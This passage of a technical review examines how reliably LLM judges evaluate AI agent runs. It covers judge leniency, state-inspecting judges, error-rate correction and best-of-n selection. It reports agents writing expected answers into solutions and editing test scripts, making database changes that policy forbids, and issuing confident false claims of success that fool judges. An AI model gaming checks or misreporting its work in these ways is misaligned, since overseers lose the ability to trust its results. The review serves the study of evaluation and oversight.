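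Advani also trained simple classifiers on word frequencies in labelled runs, and they reached an AUROC of about 0.83 on new tasks. When a classifier flagged the most suspicious 10% of runs, it found 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge, though half its flags were false alarms. Such a classifier could help a developer decide which runs to check by hand, but it would make a poor optimisation target because an optimiser can change the agent's wording. In a preliminary test, rewriting honest admissions of failure in a confident style changed the verdicts of both classifiers and judges in roughly 20–25% of cases.

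A judge can also be consistent and still wrong. When Im had GPT-4.1 mini judge each tau2-bench transcript twice, it repeated its verdict 98.2% of the time but matched the database check on only 56.2% of the 2,160 runs. In nearly all the disagreements, the judge was more lenient than the check. It passed 929 of the 1,007 runs that the check failed, and failed only 17 that the check passed. Averaging more verdicts from the same judge would not remove this error.

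Two people then labelled 120 of the runs without seeing any automatic verdict. They confirmed 11 in which the agent had changed the database when it should have changed nothing, as in the cancellation against policy described earlier. The judge passed all 11. The record included the tool calls that made the changes, so the judge could have known that the database had changed. Im added the policy document to the prompt, and the judge still passed all 11. Long tool results and transcripts had been shortened in the judge's input, so Im also tried the full text. Given the full text, the judge passed 10 of the 11 without the policy and all 11 with it.

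A rule that used no language model caught all 11. It fails a run if the task called for a database change and none occurred, or if a change occurred that the task did not call for. For the refund agent, it would fail every run that issued a refund to a customer who was not entitled to one. But someone has to specify whether each task calls for a change, which is a small piece of ground truth that the judge never had. The rule also ignores the content of the change, so it would pass a refund of the wrong amount. The annotators found 53 runs with a wrong decision about changing the database, and the rule missed 29 of them. In 25 of those 29, the agent made a change that the task called for, but with the wrong content or at the wrong time.

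Two annotators labelled runs by whether the agent had handled the task correctly. The rule agreed with their labels in an estimated 77% of runs, the judge in 58% and the database check in 82%. Because the annotators were Im and a colleague, the labels are less independent than outsiders' would be.

Shortening the evidence can also make a judge reject correct work. In some runs, Im had a model approve or reject each database change before it happened, but the model saw only the first 800 characters of each message. In one retail run, the order's status appeared at character 950 of a tool result, and the model rejected a legitimate change five times because it couldn't see that status. The run then ended without the change. Developers who summarise or cut long transcripts before judging them risk the same mistake.

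Even a complete transcript can lack the fact that should decide the judge's verdict. *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World* (Setia, Neekhra and Gupta, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent that emails a slide deck to an internal group, as instructed. The transcript looks routine, but the group includes an outside address, which the judge could discover only by checking the membership list.

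### Files and diffs

In programming tasks, the agent's work is text that a judge can read. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave coding agents 154 hard problems and test files that the agents could read and edit. An agent could cheat by writing the expected answers into its solution. The judge received the problem and the final solution file, but not the transcript.

That was enough to catch most cheating. On problems with a clear specification, human review found no errors by GPT-4.1 or Claude Sonnet 3.5, and one false accusation by GPT-5. On nine ambiguous problems, where the tests rejected some valid answers, even the better judges made several errors, though people could reasonably disagree about those cases.

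Hidden tests added little. Three flawed solutions passed both the visible and hidden tests because the tests covered too few situations, and some honest solutions failed a hidden test on an edge case. A judge that reads the code can therefore be a better guide than incomplete tests.

The evidence is thin, however, with only 12 confirmed cases among 308 solutions. People reviewed mainly the solutions that some automatic method had flagged, so cheating that every method missed would count as honest work. The solution file also doesn't show whether the agent tampered with the tests. Gabor and colleagues checked for that separately and caught one agent modifying the test script.

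### The signup-page experiment

Reading the files is less useful when success depends on how people respond to them. In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, Park and Choi (2026) had an agent edit a website's landing page, signup steps and marketing text to increase signups. The true outcome came from a simulator, which calculated how many of a fixed group of visitors would sign up based on four features of the site: whether it had a clear call to action, its page size, the number of signup steps and the length of the text. The simulator reused the same random numbers in every cycle of a run, so chance could not make a harmful edit look like an improvement. The agent had no access to the simulator.

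In each cycle, the agent proposed a change and an evaluator accepted or rejected it. Accepted changes went live, and the system rolled back the rest. Park and Choi kept the agent and the task the same and compared three evaluators:

- One relied on the agent's own report.
- Another was a judge using a stronger model than the agent. It read the agent's summary, the complete files, the diff and its own past verdicts. Its prompt demanded evidence, made rejection the default and warned that attractive additions could bloat the page.
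- The last accepted a change only if simulated signups rose.

Each evaluator governed three runs of six cycles, for 54 cycles. The agent claimed an improvement in all 54, but signups did not rise in 56% of them. The counts below are calculated from the published rates, and the signup figures are averages over three runs, starting from 33.3.

| Evaluator | Unhelpful changes accepted | Improvements accepted | Highest signups | Final signups |
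|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's report | 10 of 10 | 8 of 8 | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| Text-reading judge | 4 of 10 | 5 of 8 | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| Simulated signups | 0 of 10 | 8 of 8 | 113.0 | 113.0 |

Four of the nine changes the judge accepted (44%) reduced signups. It also rejected three of eight real improvements (38%). Its reasons were plausible. It accepted a styled banner with a list of benefits as a clean change that would make signing up easier, but the heavier page reduced signups by 23. It gave broken links as its reason for rejecting two rewrites that would have added 15 and 16 signups. The judge could work out the page's size from the files, but it had no information on how much size mattered to these visitors.

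One rejected improvement removed the email verification step. This produced seven more signups in the simulator, but the judge objected that it would only inflate the number of unverified signups. A real business might well agree with the judge.

Park and Choi ran the same comparison on a task with five listed requirements, including an email field, exactly three signup steps and 40 to 80 words of text. The judge could check all five in the files, and it accepted every useful change and rejected every useless one. The agent's own report was still unreliable, since half of the changes accepted based on it achieved nothing.

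The evaluator based on simulated signups also gave the agent the number of signups each change had gained or lost, which might have helped it think of better changes. Park and Choi therefore ran a version that reported only acceptance or rejection. Over three runs each, this version ended with an average of 110.0 signups (range 104 to 122), against 113.0 (range 92 to 130) when the agent also saw the numbers. Most of the benefit seems to have come from keeping the right changes, but with so few runs and such wide ranges, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit from the numbers.

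Even with the agent's own report as the evaluator, signups more than doubled, because the first changes were easy wins. In one of those runs, three changes raised signups from 33 to 104, and three more that the agent reported just as confidently then lowered them to 91. A developer who checked the evaluator only on early changes would have found it reliable. The judge did somewhat better, closing 28% of the gap between accepting every change and using the true outcome.

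The experiment is a pilot with one agent model and one open-ended task. Park and Choi chose how the simulated visitors respond, and they acknowledge that other choices would change the size of the gap. They also changed their main measure. The draft plan counted only accepted changes with exactly zero effect, and by that definition all three evaluators scored a perfect zero on the signup task, because the unhelpful changes they accepted were all harmful. Counting the harmful changes is more sensible, but the headline result therefore departs from the original plan.

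### Live system state

A judge with tools, which You et al. call an agentic judge, can look for missing evidence instead of relying on what is in its prompt. To check a refund, it could query the order database, although it would still have to work out which entry was correct.

Setia and colleagues tested how much inspecting the final state helps a judge detect harm by agents, such as stolen files or destructive edits. They kept the model and the definition of harm the same and changed only what the judge could observe. One version read the transcript, and another inspected the final state with read-only tools. Of 127 confirmed harms, both versions caught 66, the state judge alone caught another 33, the transcript judge alone caught 10, and both missed 18.

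The state judge's advantage depended on how much the agent's actions revealed about their effects. A reader can usually tell what a typed command does, unlike a mouse click. In tasks that used typed commands, the state judge caught 89% of harms and the transcript judge 68%. In a web browser, the figures were 95% and 23%. In a third set of general computer tasks, the transcript judge did slightly better, with 67% against 64%. In most of the harms that only the transcript judge caught, the agent obeyed an instruction it should have refused, which left the system unchanged. The state judge also missed a deletion because it couldn't tell a deleted file from one that had never existed.

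Flagging a run when either judge raised an alarm would have caught 86% of the harms. It would also have produced more false alarms, since the state judge wrongly flagged 14 of 86 harmless runs and the transcript judge 6. A single judge given both kinds of evidence did not do as well as the two separate judges together. On the general computer tasks, it made 12.6 tool calls per run, compared with 24.1 for the state judge, perhaps because having the agent's account led it to check less.

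Inspecting the state also makes it harder for the agent's account to influence the verdict. Setia and colleagues added wording to the task that presented the action as authorised, but kept the commands and their effects the same. The transcript judge went from catching four of six harms to catching one, though the sample is too small for the drop to be statistically significant. The state judge caught all six in both cases.

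In *AJ-Bench*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether tools help judges recognise completed tasks. They collected 516 agent runs involving web search, files, databases and office software. For the file, database and office tasks, they recreated the final state so a judge could inspect it. They report the F1 score, which combines the share of passed runs that had succeeded with the share of successful runs that the judge passed. Tools raised F1 from 59.0 to 72.4 for GPT-5 mini and from 64.5 to 77.3 for DeepSeek-V3.2.

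An optimiser is especially likely to exploit false acceptances, and a higher F1 score does not always mean fewer of them. On spreadsheet tasks, tools cut GPT-5 mini's false acceptance rate from 37% to 9%. On file tasks, DeepSeek's rate stayed at about 49% with tools, and its F1 score improved because it rejected far fewer successes. On one group of search tasks, DeepSeek's false acceptance rate rose from 21% to 36%.

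Most of DeepSeek's remaining errors came from misreading what its tools returned or drawing the wrong conclusion from correct evidence. In one case, the agent had to move all files with duplicate content into a separate folder. The judge confirmed that one copy of each was still in the original folder but accepted the agent's reading of the task as "defensible and consistent".

Inspecting the result can also distract a judge from how the agent achieved it. *AgentHorizon* (2026), a study of judges for long computer tasks, warns that a judge may confirm that the requested output exists but miss an action that makes the run unacceptable. It advises against assuming that more tools make a judge more accurate.

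Cost matters too, because an optimiser may need thousands of verdicts. Setia and colleagues' state judge cost about $0.51 per run with GPT-4.1 and $0.04 with a DeepSeek model.

### Access and judge quality

Park and Choi conclude that the gap between their judge and the true outcome came from what the judge could access, not from its quality. Their checklist task supports this, since the same judge made no errors once it had the criteria for success. But in the signup task, the judge could already read the entire site and only lacked a rule for how visitors would respond. The evaluator that outperformed it used the true outcome. The experiment therefore shows that results were worse when the optimisation loop left out the true outcome. It doesn't show that a judge with more access to the system would have closed the gap, or that a better model would have gained nothing.

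Other studies vary access and quality more directly, and they don't support a general ranking of the two. Advani gave the judges the full task specification, which even the agents had not seen, and the best AUROC was still only 0.63. In Im's study, neither the policy nor the full transcript helped GPT-4.1 mini much, but using a better model improved the results. With the full transcript and no policy, GPT-5.6 Sol passed 6 of the 11 forbidden changes instead of 10, and its agreement with the human labels on task correctness was 74% instead of 60%. Adding the policy made it too strict. It caught all 11 forbidden changes but rejected 40 of the 55 runs that the annotators considered correct in every respect, up from 11 without the policy.

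Shi and colleagues also found mixed results. Gemini 3 Pro scored 75.1 without tools, higher than GPT-5 mini with tools but lower than DeepSeek with tools. Giving a model tools usually raised its score, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 dropped from 69.8 to 62.7 on file tasks when it had them.

Access to more evidence matters most when the judge can't see the fact that should decide its verdict, such as what a mouse click did or how a visitor responded. A better model can then only guess better, and an optimiser can exploit its wrong guesses. When the fact is already in the transcript, the judge is limited by its ability to use it. A developer can find out which problem a judge has by asking people to decide from the same evidence.

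Im's annotators provide a rough version of this test. They worked from the policy, the transcript and a record of database changes, which is close to what the judge with the policy received. Before any discussion, they agreed in 84% of runs on whether the agent had handled the task correctly, so a better judge could probably extract much more from that evidence. They agreed in only 65% on whether the agent had followed the policy. More database access would not settle many of those disagreements, because the annotators first had to agree on what counted as a violation.

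## How often judges err, and how the errors change with the agent

Even with all the evidence it needs, a judge can fail a correct refund or pass an incorrect one. Accuracy combines these two kinds of error, although they affect an optimisation loop very differently.

### Error rates

The true-positive rate, T, is the share of successful runs that the judge passes. The false acceptance rate, F, is the share of failed runs that it passes. Youden's index is Y = T − F. It equals 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that passes everything or passes runs at random.

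If an agent's true success rate is p, the share of its runs that the judge passes is

q = Tp + F(1 − p) = F + Yp.

Suppose a judge has T = 0.90 and F = 0.30, and the refund agent truly succeeds on 60% of requests, so the judged success rate is 66%. If a new prompt raises true success to 70% and the error rates stay the same, the judged rate rises to 72%, a gain of six points instead of ten. Stable error rates multiply every true difference by Y (T − F, here 0.60). A lenient judge therefore makes improvements harder to detect, but it still ranks two versions correctly on average if it is equally lenient towards both.

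Many studies report precision, which is the share of the runs passed by the judge that actually succeeded. Precision depends on the agent as well as the judge. The judge above has a precision of 82% when the agent succeeds on 60% of requests, but only 43% when it succeeds on 20%.

### Random and directional errors

Some errors are random, so a judge may reverse its verdict when asked again. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026), three judges marked 100 coding patches a second time and repeated 86–91% of their verdicts. Averaging several verdicts reduces random errors but not directional ones, such as GPT-4.1 mini's leniency in Im's study.

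Researchers have documented several directional biases in LLM judges, which can favour an answer because of its position in the prompt, because it is longer, or because it reads like text that a similar model would write. Swapping the order of two answers exposes position bias, but an optimiser can exploit length bias by making the agent write more.

Evidence is mixed on whether judges favour agents built on their own model family. In *GAUGE*, Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026) had judges from Anthropic and OpenAI score the same customer-service conversations on a seven-point scale. The Anthropic judge gave higher scores overall, and its margin over the OpenAI judge was 0.75 points larger for Anthropic's agents than for others. But in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, which covers agents that operate phones, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) found that a Qwen judge was harsher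 on the failures of its own family's agent, and that GPT-5 mini showed no clear preference.

### Measured error rates

*AGENTREWARDBENCH* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) compared the verdicts of 12 judges with expert labels on 1,302 runs by four web agents. The most precise judge, GPT-4o, had a precision of 69.8%, so about three in ten of the runs it passed had failed. It passed 83.1% of the runs that had succeeded.

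The rule-based checks that came with the tasks had a precision of 83.8% but passed only 55.9% of true successes, partly because a fixed rule can reject a valid solution that its author didn't foresee. An optimiser using these rules would discard nearly half of the successful runs, while one using GPT-4o would keep many failures.

The judges' precision is low partly because the agents seldom succeeded. In the runs that Li reanalysed, success rates ranged from 17% to 33%. If a quarter of runs succeed, GPT-4o's figures imply that it accepts about 12% of failed runs. If the agent succeeded half the time and GPT-4o's error rates stayed the same, its precision would be about 87%.

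The results for phone agents look better. Wang and colleagues tested six judging methods with five models each on 931 runs, 53% of which succeeded, and accuracy ranged from 76% to 91%. The best combination of method and model matched the final human labels about as often as two annotators agreed with each other before discussion. It was also one of the simplest, with Gemini 3 Flash reading up to 48 screenshots.

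Judges with the same accuracy can err in opposite directions. On one subset of the phone tasks, GPT-5.2 and a Qwen model were both right 88.8% of the time. GPT-5.2 had a precision of 93.7% but passed only 75.6% of successes, while Qwen had a precision of 80.2% and passed 93.6%. Qwen judges often overlooked a condition in the request, such as the requirement that a car park be the nearest one. GPT-5 mini tended to be too strict, for instance when the last screenshot no longer showed a task the agent had completed earlier.

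Agreement can be much higher when the judge has a detailed rubric. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tests phone agents on vague requests such as booking the user's usual restaurant. Human annotators checked the judge on 100 runs and agreed with it on 95.7% of the rubric's criteria and 97.0% of whole-task verdicts. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.89 for the criteria and 0.94 for the whole-task verdicts.

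This judge received the hidden facts that determine success, including the restaurant, time and party size the user wanted, so it mainly had to compare the run with a known answer. Judging would be harder with only the user's vague request. A developer who can write a rubric containing such facts for every task already has much of the ground truth.

### Approving a judge

Developers often approve a judge as a training reward after a single check against human labels. In *ParaAgent*, for example, Yue, Wang and colleagues (2026) train a model to find and use unfamiliar tools. The judge decides whether the answer is complete and correct, whether its claims match the tool results, and whether those results were sufficient for the task. A run gets 1.5 points for its answer if all three verdicts are positive, and at most 0.5 otherwise. On 100 human-labelled runs, the judge agreed with the labels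 89% of the time on the first verdict, 83% on the second and 81% on the third, and the researchers concluded that it provides a reliable reward.

The full reward depends on all three verdicts, and these figures are consistent with the judge matching all three human labels on as few as 53 runs or as many as 81. They also don't separate false acceptances from false rejections, and the check can't show how the judge will treat outputs from later, better-trained versions of the agent. The training seems to have worked, since API accuracy on a separate, programmatically scored test rose from 43.5% to 58.0%, but this judge was only one part of the reward.

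The question that human raters answer also matters. Bodhwani and colleagues asked three people to rate how satisfying 150 customer-service conversations were, without telling them whether the agent had succeeded. The agent had failed the customer's task in 57.5% of the conversations rated as satisfying and in 57.3% of the whole sample, so satisfaction carried essentially no information about success. A judge that scored satisfaction without seeing the task or the tool calls agreed closely with the human ratings, and its scores were just as uninformative about success.

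A different judge in the same study read the full transcript and was told to prioritise policy and task resolution. Of the conversations it passed, 20.0% had failed, compared with 40.2% of all conversations in that larger set. Agreement with people is therefore useful evidence only if those people judge the outcome the developer cares about.

### False acceptance and agent capability

A judge's error rate on one agent may not apply to another. Li tested this with 35 public submissions to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents fix real software issues and the repository's tests check their patches. All 35 use the same simple agent program, mini-SWE-agent, but differ in model, settings or program version. Their success rates on 250 issues ranged from 20.0% to 77.6%.

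Each judge saw the repository's name, the issue and the patch, but not the test results or which agent wrote the patch. Li planned to use four judges, but Claude Opus 5.5 became unavailable partway through, so the main analysis covers the other three on 8,743 patches.

| Judge | Median false acceptance (range across agents) | Median true-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.7% (7.5–95.0%) | 90.4% |
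| GPT-5 mini | 66.0% (9.5–90.0%) | 86.9% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 40.0% (2.0–69.0%) | 77.8% |

The judges passed most good patches but also a large share of bad ones, and they passed bad patches more often when these came from stronger agents. Different agents fail on different issues, so Li compared failed patches for the same issue. The judges passed failures from the better half of the agents 21–26 percentage points more often than failures from the weaker half. The rank correlation between an agent's success rate and this measure of false acceptance averaged 0.82. Stronger agents' good patches also passed more often, but the increase was smaller, so the judges were worse at telling stronger agents' good patches from their bad ones.

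One possible explanation is that the tests rejected correct patches from the stronger agents. To check, Li had GPT-5.5 review a sample of the patches, given the maintainers' own fix and the tests. Its verdict differed from the test result for 23% of the failed patches that most judges had accepted, so the actual false acceptance rates are probably somewhat lower. But it differed about equally often for strong and weak agents, which suggests that faulty tests don't explain the trend. Human reviewers had not yet checked the patches.

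The pattern also appeared in eight configurations of another coding agent, OpenHands, where the correlation averaged 0.94. That follow-up used the same 250 issues, so it extends the finding to more agents but not to new tasks. Li found a similar trend in the AgentRewardBench data, but with only four web agents it was too weak to be statistically conclusive.

Li's submissions were separate public releases, not successive stages of optimisation against these judges. But the trend is worrying because, if optimisation really improves the agent, the judge may become more lenient towards the agent's remaining failures.

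Li expected that one cause was that some failures are near misses, which would make judges more lenient on issues that many other agents had solved. The web-agent data fitted this, but on SWE-bench false acceptance fell by 38–48 points as the share of other agents that had solved the issue rose from none to all.

The agent's own description of its work may also cause judges to err, since Advani found that confident closing messages mislead them. Li tested this with 21 agents and 100 issues, giving each judge the patch alone, the patch with the agent's final message about it, and the patch with the same agent's message about a different issue. Adding the correct message changed false acceptance by −1.5, −0.5 and +0.6 points for the three judges, and none of these changes was statistically distinguishable from zero. The results make an increase of more than about 3.5 points unlikely. The message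 may have had so little effect because the judges could read the patch itself. Li didn't test judges that must rely on the agent's account or that read a whole transcript.

### Comparing two versions

A change in false acceptance can hide a decline in quality. Suppose a new prompt lowers the refund agent's true success from 60% to 58%, but also makes its mistakes look more convincing. The judge's true-positive rate stays at 0.90, while its false acceptance rate rises from 0.30 to 0.45. Judged success before and after the change is

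0.90 × 0.60 + 0.30 × 0.40 = 66.0%,

0.90 × 0.58 + 0.45 × 0.42 = 71.1%.

The optimiser would keep the worse prompt because it appears to be five points better. With stable error rates, the two-point decline would have shown up as a drop of only 1.2 points. A much smaller rise in false acceptance, from 0.30 to 0.33, would have been enough to cancel that drop.

To see how often this happens with real agents, Li chose 20 pairs of successive versions before reading any verdicts. With three judges, this gave 60 comparisons, and in 32 of them the judged difference between versions differed detectably from what stable error rates would have produced. In simulations of a judge whose errors didn't depend on the agent, this happened in about 1% of comparisons.

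The effect on decisions was milder. Someone relying on the judge's scores alone would have declared an upgrade that the tests couldn't confirm in eight comparisons, and missed an improvement that the tests did confirm in three. No judge confidently preferred a version that the tests showed to be worse. These 11 wrong or premature decisions were fewer than the simulated judge would have produced, probably because the newer versions, which the real judges treated leniently, were often real improvements.

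That leniency can still produce convincing gains in judged success when test success has not improved. One pair combined a new version of the agent program with a higher effort setting for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Test success fell by 0.4 points, but judged success rose by 8.0 points with GPT-5 mini as the judge and by 9.6 with GPT-6 Sol. The 95% confidence intervals for both judges' gains excluded zero.

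A clear reversal did occur when Li had judges compare two older customer-service agents on τ-bench. On retail tasks, GPT-4o's true success rate was 9.0 points lower than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, but GPT-6 Sol rated GPT-4o 17.8 points higher than Claude. The retail policy forbids the agent from calling a tool and writing to the customer in the same turn. All of Claude's conversations broke this rule, as did 43% of GPT-4o's successful retail conversations. The database check does not test for this rule, but the judge's instructions required the agent to follow the policy, and about a third of the judge's reasons for rejecting Claude's successful conversations mentioned the rule. The judge may therefore have been right about the policy but still a poor substitute for the database check.

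Combining judges by requiring three of four to pass a conversation reduced the error in the retail comparison to 0.5 points, because their biases partly cancelled out. But on SWE-bench, the judges shared a tendency to favour stronger agents, and a majority vote did not remove it.

Bodhwani and colleagues show that a judge can rank a wide range of agents well and still often prefer the worse of two similar ones. They tested 25 configurations of 14 models on customer-service tasks. The judge's ranking correlated at 0.94 with the ranking by true success. When two agents' success rates were at least ten percentage points apart, the judge preferred the worse one less than 1% of the time. When the gap was smaller, it did so in 27 of 87 pairs, or 31%.

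Some of those errors may reflect chance in the measured success rates, and the 95% confidence interval for the error rate runs from 12% to 50%, the rate expected from coin flips. Averaging four judges produced the same 27 errors. Skipping pairs whose score difference was within sampling noise reduced the error rate on the remaining pairs to 14.8%. An optimiser that makes small edits will mostly face close comparisons, so a high correlation across very different agents is weak evidence that the judge will guide it well.

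### Correction with old error rates

If a developer knows a judge's error rates, rearranging the earlier formula gives an estimate of true success:

p = (q − F) / Y.

Epidemiologists use the same method, called the Rogan–Gladen correction, to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. To avoid labelling new runs, a developer might measure T and F on labelled runs of the old agent and apply them to every later version, which is called transported calibration.

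In the refund example, the correction gives the right answer for the old prompt, (0.66 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 60%. For the new prompt, it gives (0.711 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 68.5%. The true decline of 2 points looked like a gain of 5.1 points before the correction and 8.5 after it. Dividing by Y restores real differences to their full size, but it also magnifies the effect of the new prompt's higher false acceptance rate from 6.3 points to 10.5. Using the new prompt's own error rates would have given the correct 58%, but measuring them requires labelled runs of the new prompt.

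Li found that transported calibration made 59 of the 60 SWE-bench comparisons worse, raising the average error in the difference between two versions from 3.8 to 19.5 points. The judges' median Youden indices were between 0.19 and 0.38, so the correction typically multiplied any shift in the error rates by about three to five. It also multiplied sampling noise, but noise alone doesn't explain the result, because the correction raised the average error by a factor of only 1.7 with the simulated judge, compared with 5.2 with the real ones. The increase in error also depended on the judge, and was only from 3.5 to 5.2 points on the patches that Claude Opus 5.5 marked before it became unavailable.

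A result in Huang (2026), *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, seems to contradict this. Huang calibrated evaluators of web agents on some agents and tested them on an agent left out of the calibration. In all eight tests, calibration reduced the Brier loss, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability of success and the actual outcome.

Both results can be true because they measure different things. Suppose that, of the runs a judge passes, 70% are correct for the old agents and 60% for the new one. Treating each pass as certain success gives a Brier loss of 0.40 on the new agent's passed runs. Using the old agents' 70% as the predicted chance of success reduces the loss to 0.25. The individual predictions improve because they are less overconfident, but they still overstate the success rate of the new agent's passed runs by ten percentage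 points, which is enough to reverse a close comparison.

### Adding a judge to labelled tasks

The safer option is to check the true outcomes of both versions on a random sample of tasks. A judge's scores on the remaining tasks can then make the estimate more precise without our having to rely on them alone. In Li's simulations with 80 labelled tasks, adding the judge's scores narrowed the 95% confidence interval for the difference between two versions by only about 5%, from 14.9 points wide with the labels alone to 14.2 points.

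The gain is small because two versions of an agent usually succeed and fail on the same tasks. Only the tasks where their outcomes differ show which version is better, and the judges were poor at spotting those differences. The median correlation between the judged and true differences was 0.21. On the AgentRewardBench data, where the correlation was 0.46, adding a judge narrowed the interval by 13%.

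Small differences therefore take many labels to confirm. Li considers two versions whose true success rates differ by five percentage points and whose outcomes differ on a quarter of tasks. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference on future tasks, a developer would need to label about 778 tasks without a judge, or 613 with a judge as informative as the median AgentRewardBench judge.

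## Choosing the best of several attempts

Picking the attempt that the judge scores highest out of n is the mildest form of optimisation. The agent stays the same, so the result depends only on how much the attempts vary and how well the judge ranks them. At very large n, the selected attempt can be one of those the judge overrates most, as in Gao and colleagues' curves, but most developers generate between two and twenty attempts.

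Recovery measures how much of the possible gain the judge obtains:

recovery = (selected − random) / (perfect − random).

The three terms are the average true outcomes of the judge's choice, a random choice and a perfect choice. Suppose a single attempt by the refund agent is right on 60% of requests, and at least one of four attempts is right on 80%. If the judge's choices are right on 70%, recovery is 50%.

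### Task averages and deviations

Each score has a part that all attempts at a task share and a part that belongs to the single attempt. For attempt i at task t, write

J(t,i) = a(t) + u(t,i) and R(t,i) = b(t) + v(t,i),

where a(t) and b(t) are the averages over all the attempts the agent might make at that task. Every attempt at the task has the same a(t), so only the deviation u affects which one the judge picks.

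The overall correlation between J and R mixes the two parts, because

Cov(J, R) = Cov(a, b) + Cov(u, v).

A judge that recognises easy requests can therefore have a high overall correlation even if it cannot tell a correct refund from an incorrect one on the same request. In the earlier example of an agent that gained polish by skipping policy checks, the overall correlation was 0.76, but the correlation within each request was −1.

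If the deviations are jointly normal and independent from one attempt to the next, recovery equals the within-task correlation, ρ. When u and v are measured in standard deviations, an attempt with judge deviation u has an expected true deviation of ρu, and the other attempts' scores add no information about it. The chosen attempt has the largest u, so its expected true deviation is ρ × E[max u]. Perfect selection achieves E[max v], which equals E[max u] because u and v have the same distribution. A random choice has an expected true deviation of 0, so recovery is ρ × E[max u] / E[max u] = ρ. Under this model, selecting with a judge whose ρ is 0.3 therefore yields 30% of the possible gain, whether there are four attempts or forty.

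Agents' outcomes are often pass or fail, which the normal model doesn't describe. Suppose one of two attempts succeeded, and the judge passes successes at rate T and failures at rate F, with independent errors. If a coin flip settles ties, the judge picks the success with probability

T(1 − F) + ½[TF + (1 − T)(1 − F)] = ½(1 + T − F).

A random choice succeeds half the time, so recovery on such pairs is T − F, which is Youden's index. The judges in Li's study had median indices of 0.19 to 0.38, and would recover 19–38% of the gain if their T and F were the same among attempts at the same issue. Those rates may differ, because task difficulty can inflate the index as it inflates a correlation. A judge that passes every attempt at easy tasks and fails every attempt at hard ones may have a high index overall but would recover none of the gain.

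### The Chatbot Arena study

In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) measured this gap on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people chat with anonymous models. For each prompt, the judge scored four responses from 0 to 100. Three came from Llama 3.3 70B, one of them with a different system prompt, and the fourth came from a larger Llama model. All were single chat responses rather than agent runs.

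The judge's scores had an overall correlation of 0.47 with the reference labels, but only 0.27 within prompts. Recovery was 21.0% (95% confidence interval 18.9% to 23.3%). The judge picked the best response 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing.

Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the labels. Given those shares, the judge's ranking of responses to the same prompt contributes only about 0.06 of the overall correlation of 0.47 between scores and labels. A judge that predicted the prompt averages equally well but scored the responses to each prompt at random would still have shown an overall correlation of about 0.41.

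The choice of candidates also affects the results. When Landesberg added deliberately unhelpful responses, the overall correlation rose to 0.82 and recovery to 67.2%, although the judge was no better at separating the original four. Recovery measured on a mixture of good and terrible attempts is therefore weak evidence of how well a judge chooses among similar ones.

Rescaling the scores to match the labels doesn't help, because any increasing function leaves the same response on top. Across five judges, this kind of calibration raised the overall correlation by about 23% on average and lowered recovery by 0.3 percentage points.

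The reference labels, which the study treated as the true outcome, were probably a model's scores rather than human verdicts. Landesberg took them from an existing dataset, and *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) describes what appear to be the same prompts and responses, labelled with quality scores from GPT-5. The 2025 paper names the much cheaper GPT-4.1 nano as the judge being tested, while the 2026 paper names GPT-5. If GPT-5 filled both roles, the study measured how well GPT-5 agrees with itself.

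A test with objective labels gives similar results. On 512 mathematics problems with 32 answers each, the overall correlation was 0.38, the within-problem correlation was 0.30, and recovery was 30%. The two correlations are closer here because 70% of the variance in correctness lies within problems.

Landesberg also ran five judges on a shared sample of 500 Arena prompts:

| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Tied pairs | Recovery |
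|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 25% | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 60% | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 58% | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 55% | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 61% | 18.6% |

The within-prompt correlation predicts recovery to within about six percentage points for all five judges, so the normal model works fairly well here. GPT-5.2 may have such a large lead partly because it is related to the model that seems to have produced the labels.

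In most uses of best-of-n, all the attempts come from one model. Landesberg tested this with four responses from Llama 3.3 70B to each of 24 prompts, using GPT-5.2's scores as the labels. The correlation was 0.70 overall and 0.29 within prompts, but recovery was only 2.2%. With so few prompts, the recovery figure could easily be far off.

### Ties and pairwise judging

In the main study, the formula predicts a recovery of 27%, six points more than the judge achieved. Ties are one likely cause of the gap, because when responses tie for the top score, the choice among them is random. The judge used only about 20 different scores and gave the same score to 67% of pairs of responses to the same prompt, whereas the labels tied on 16%.

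Using a 20-level scale instead of continuous scores lowers recovery only slightly if the judge uses the whole scale. In a simulation with fixed noise, recovery was 57.6% with continuous scores, 54.9% with 20 levels and 40.8% with five. But real judges tend to give similar responses the same few scores, which makes a 20-level scale behave like a coarser one.

Ties probably don't explain the whole shortfall, though. Landesberg calculated the 0.27 correlation from the coarse scores, so it already includes some of the effect of ties. Claude Sonnet 4 tied on 60% of pairs and still did better than the formula predicts. Breaking a tie also helps only if the judge can tell, at least some of the time, which response is better. On 500 prompts, averaging five scores for each response cut ties for first place from 99% of prompts to 29%, but accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%.

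Asking the judge directly which of two responses is better seemed to reveal a lot of knowledge that its single scores had hidden. On 7,000 pairs, direct comparison cut ties from 59.8% to 3.9% and raised recovery from 21.1% to 61.2%. When the single scores tied but the labels differed, direct comparison was right 78.5% of the time. The sample included 500 easy pairs with an unhelpful response, which inflates recovery.

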